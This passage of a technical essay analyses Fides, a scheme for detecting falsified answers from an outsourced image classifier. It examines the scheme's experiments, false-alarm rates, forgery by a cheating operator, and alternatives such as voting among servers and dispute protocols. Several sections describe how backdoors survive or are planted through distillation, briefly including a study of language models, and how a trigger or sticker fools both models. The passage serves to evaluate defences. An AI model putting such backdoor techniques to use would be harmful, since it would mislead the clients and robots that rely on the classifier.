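Kumar and colleagues define the task as a game between a challenger, the defender, and an adversary. The challenger trains a model F and gives the adversary full access to it. The adversary takes an input x with its genuine answer y, makes a false answer ỹ, and gives the challenger both answers. The challenger runs a detection algorithm to pick the genuine one, and the adversary wins if the challenger picks ỹ. The adversary knows the detection algorithm, but the challenger doesn't know the attack.

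The robot's task is harder than the challenger's because the robot must accept or reject a single answer, while the challenger compares a genuine answer with a false one and knows that exactly one is false. The game therefore has no equivalent of the robot rejecting an honest answer. It also treats whatever F returns as genuine, so a backdoor already in F counts as correct behaviour.

To train the detector, the owner uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learn by competing. The generator G starts as a copy of the service model with four extra layers, and learns to produce false posterior vectors. The detector D learns to output a number near 1 for honest answers and near 0 for false ones. With S for the service model and V for the verification model, the objective is

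min over G, max over D of E[ ln D(S(x), V(x)) + ln(1 − D(G(x), V(x))) − ln(1 − G_y(x)) ]

where G_y(x) is the probability that the generator gives to the true class. The detector raises the first two terms by telling the answers apart. The generator lowers the second by fooling the detector. The last term penalises the generator for favouring the true class, since otherwise it could simply learn to reproduce the service model's honest answers.

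This training doesn't need a library of known attacks, so the detector may cope better with new ones. But its performance depends on the variety of forgeries in its training, and a real attacker can look for a kind the generator never produced.

Another small network, trained at the same time, is meant to correct falsified answers. It sorts each case into one of five groups: both models right, only the service model right, only the verification model right, both wrong in the same way, or both wrong in different ways. If it picks a group in which the verification model is right, the robot can use that model's label. The other three groups are less helpful, because they indicate that the verification model is wrong, but the robot still has no genuine answer from the service model.

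### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tested three pairs of service and verification models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: ResNet-152 with ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 with DenseNet-121, and EfficientNet-B7 with EfficientNet-B0. The verification models, listed second, had 8% to 42% as many parameters as the service models. For each dataset, they took about 9,000 pictures, applied the attacks, and added the service model's honest answers to the test.

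They report an average detection accuracy of 91.15%. The results by attack, as ranges over the three pairs, are less even.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 95–97% | 90–93% | 82–84% |
| Advanced switching | 95–98% | 82–90% | 76–79% |
| Adversarial examples | 89–96% | 93–96% | 85–88% |
| Backdoor in the service model | 95–98% | 97% | 88–89% |

The accuracy given in the text for ImageNet is more than 87%, but the simple average of the twelve ImageNet figures is 84%, and accuracy against advanced switching is well below that. The higher number may come from weighting the attacks differently or counting the honest answers separately. For a client worried about a capable operator, the 76% to 79% range is the better guide.

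The repair network was right 80% of the time on average, counting only attacks that the detector had caught.

On CIFAR-10, the verification models' accuracy was within half a point of the service models', and two of the three were slightly better. A client could have used the verification model's answer directly, without a service model or detector, and lost almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-100, only the DenseNet service model was clearly better, by 2.6 points. All three service models were clearly better only on ImageNet, by 2.4, 3.6 and 7.6 points, which is also where detection worked worst. Fides makes more sense when the service model is far better than anything that fits in the TEE, but the service and verification models would then presumably disagree more often, which would make detection even harder.

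Speed is the main argument for the design. Kumar and colleagues found that running the verification model in the TEE was 1.7 to 25.7 times as fast as running the whole service model there, and 4.8 to 26.4 times as fast as Slalom's check of every matrix product. The detector added less than 0.26 milliseconds on a phone, a desktop computer and a small networked device.

The comparison with Slalom is rough. The researchers reimplemented only its verification step and ran the tests one after another, which slowed it down. They also left out the time Slalom spends entering and leaving the TEE, which made it look faster. All the server tests ran on an Intel Xeon processor with 64 gigabytes of protected memory, far more than a small server in a shop is likely to have. Even on that hardware, the DenseNet verification model took 130 milliseconds longer than its service model did on a graphics processor,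 so it would miss a limit of 100 milliseconds per frame.

### How many alarms are real

An accuracy of 91% combines missed attacks with false alarms, and clients need to know each rate separately. Suppose that the detector catches 91% of false answers and accepts 91% of honest ones, and that 1% of answers are false. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are false and the detector flags 91 of them. It also flags 9% of the 9,900 honest answers, which is 891. Of the 982 alarms,

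91 / 982 ≈ 9%

are real. At ten frames a second, the robot would get nearly one false alarm every second. If only one answer in 100,000 were false, about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

An accepted answer does become more reliable. In the same example, the detector misses 9 false answers and accepts 9,009 honest ones, so the share of false answers among those the robot acts on falls from 1% to 0.1%. Whether that is worth the alarms depends on how disruptive each alarm is. Alarms may be more acceptable if the robot slows down for a moment than if it calls a human operator.

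Many false alarms come from natural disagreement between the two models, and a sign that confuses the verification model in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Waiting for several alarms in a row would therefore help less than it would if false alarms were independent. In that case, three consecutive false alarms would occur on only 0.07% of honest sequences.

### When both models make the same mistake

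Fides can't detect an error that both models share. Such an error could come from the public weights used to initialise the verification model, which Kumar and colleagues assume are trustworthy. It could also come from a backdoor in the service model, because the owner distils the verification model from the service model. If both models have the backdoor, both classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign, and the detector doesn't flag the error because their outputs agree.

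Distillation probably removes most backdoors whose designers didn't plan for it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly didn't transfer to the new model, but that backdoors designed around the data the owner was likely to use did.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that survives distillation on clean pictures. Wang and Zhao fine-tuned a clean classifier on a dataset in which 30% of the pictures had a trigger that changed each value by at most 8/255. They used steps a hundredth of the usual size and kept the last layer fixed. They suggest that this gentle training also slightly shifts the classifier's answers to clean pictures, and that a model distilled from it picks up the backdoor by copying those shifts.

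After standard distillation, the trigger worked 93% to 99% of the time on three kinds of distilled model for CIFAR-10, and 70% to 81% of the time on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. On models without the backdoor, it produced the target label for fewer than 6% of pictures, so the trigger was not just a universal adversarial pattern. The backdoor lowered the original classifier's accuracy on clean pictures by two to three percentage points. Wang and Zhao didn't test the layer-by-layer distillation that Fides uses, which changes as few layers as possible and may pass on less of the backdoor.

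The distilled model can also acquire a backdoor when the original has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker poisoned 10% of the pictures used for distillation with altered pictures that the clean model already assigned to the target label. *Taught Well Learned Ill* describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the original model and becomes active in the distilled one. Either attack would make a Fides client reject correct answers whenever the trigger appeared, since only the verification model would be wrong.

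Wang and Zhao doubt that the dormant backdoor is really a backdoor. In their own simplified version of the attack, the trigger worked on most pictures only when it was strong enough to fool clean models too. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time at a trigger strength of 8/255 and 84% to 88% of the time at 32/255, but the stronger trigger also raised a clean model's rate of target answers by about 90 percentage points.

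An owner can reduce the risk by training the verification model on separate data and from different starting weights. The two models would then share fewer errors, but they would also disagree more often on ordinary pictures, causing more false alarms.

A vandal's sticker, or any other change already in the image when the robot sends it, can fool both models even without a backdoor. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks transferred from other networks succeeded on average 83% of the time against ResNet-50 and 87% against ResNet-152, which form one of the Fides pairs. The averages for the two DenseNet designs were 83% and 85%.

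Such rates vary with the size of the change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, follows common practice in allowing 16/255 per value, four times the budget in the ImageNet leaderboard figures given earlier. An attacker who fools both models still raises an alarm if they give different wrong answers. To make both return "speed limit", the attacker can compute the change against the sum of their losses. A distilled pair is probably easier to fool together than two unrelated models.

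### An attacker who copies the verification model

The TEE hides the verification model's weights and answers, but the operator can distil a copy from the service model and run it on each frame to estimate the hidden model's answer. The operator can also get the detector by posing as a client, because every client has one.

A forger who knows the verification model's answer still has to change the label. In the worked example, where the model returns 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09, the closest vector that puts "speed limit" level with "stop" has a divergence of about 0.035. The averaged forgery, made without a copy of the model, has a divergence of 0.036. When the verification model clearly favours the true class, knowing its answer doesn't let a forger get much closer to that answer.

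The copy is more useful for choosing when to cheat, because a forged answer can match the verification model's output almost exactly when that output is split between classes or already favours the wrong one. The ImageNet verification models were wrong on 28% to 30% of pictures, so an attacker who will accept any wrong answer has many opportunities. But making the robot misread one particular stop sign depends on the verification model's output for that sign being uncertain or wrong.

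Kumar and colleagues group forgeries made with a copied model and those made with the averaging trick as "advanced switching", and report one score for both. Their results therefore don't show how well the detector handles an attacker with a good copy of the model. They also don't include forgeries optimised against the finished detector, the kind of attack Carlini and Wagner used to defeat earlier detectors of adversarial examples.

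All of this assumes the TEE is secure. An operator who extracts its keys with one of the physical attacks described earlier can forge the verification model's answer to match the service model's. If the verification model is small enough, the robot could avoid this by running that model on its own processor, though this would be slower and use more battery.

### Comparing with the agreed model instead

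Most related work from 2025 and 2026 checks the answer against the agreed model itself, or parts of it, instead of a smaller substitute. This avoids the natural disagreement between different models, leaving only rounding differences, but each check takes more computation.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of language-model services, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can reveal even quantization, provided the auditor has a reference copy of the model. It concluded that no software-only method was robust against a determined provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs a reference copy at full precision inside a TEE and measures how far the served probabilities are from the reference copy's. Its tests include replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one and, as a milder change, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

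A TEE can check a model that is too large for it by working on one part at a time. In Jin and colleagues' system, the provider records the numbers that pass between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The client picks a block, loads it into a TEE and recomputes its output from the recorded input. If the provider substituted another model or made up the answer, the numbers won't match in at least one block. A client who checks only some of the blocks may miss the mismatch.

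### Voting among servers

A client can also do without a TEE by sending the same frame to several servers and accepting the majority's label. If each server independently returns the attacker's label 10% of the time, a majority of three does so with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

and a majority of five with probability 0.009. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which deals with fraud detection, recommends that different organisations run the servers and notes that this buys fault tolerance at the price of more inference. Three servers run the full model three times, while Fides runs it once and adds a small model.

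Kumar and colleagues object that voting ignores everything in the posterior vector except the predicted class. A client can easily fix this by comparing the full vectors. Servers that run the same model should return almost the same numbers, so even an averaged forgery would be much easier to spot than when it is compared with a smaller model's answer.

Collusion is a more serious problem. The calculation above treats the servers as independent, but one company may own several of them. If it owns 30 of the 100 servers in a pool and the robot picks three at random, at least two of the three will belong to the company 21% of the time. With five servers, it still gets a majority 16% of the time. If it owns more than half the pool, asking more servers raises its chance of getting a majority. In an open pool, one person could also register many devices under different names.

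A client can get the right answer from two servers if at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a protocol for deciding which server is right when their answers differ. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Protocols of this kind usually work by repeated halving. The client asks both servers for their state halfway through the computation, then continues with the first half if the states differ and the second half if they match. About 20 rounds narrow a dispute over a million operations to a single operation, which the client can check itself.

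If one company owns 30 of the 100 servers in the pool, it will control both of two randomly chosen servers 8.8% of the time, compared with 21% for controlling a majority of three. The client also pays for two runs instead of three. But the two servers must round their numbers exactly the same way, or honest servers will end up in disputes. Settling a dispute also takes many messages, which may be too slow for a robot that is already approaching the crossing.

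Neither voting nor a dispute protocol helps if the agreed model has a backdoor and the trigger is in the frame. Every honest server then labels the stop sign "speed limit", and a server that returned "stop" would lose the vote.
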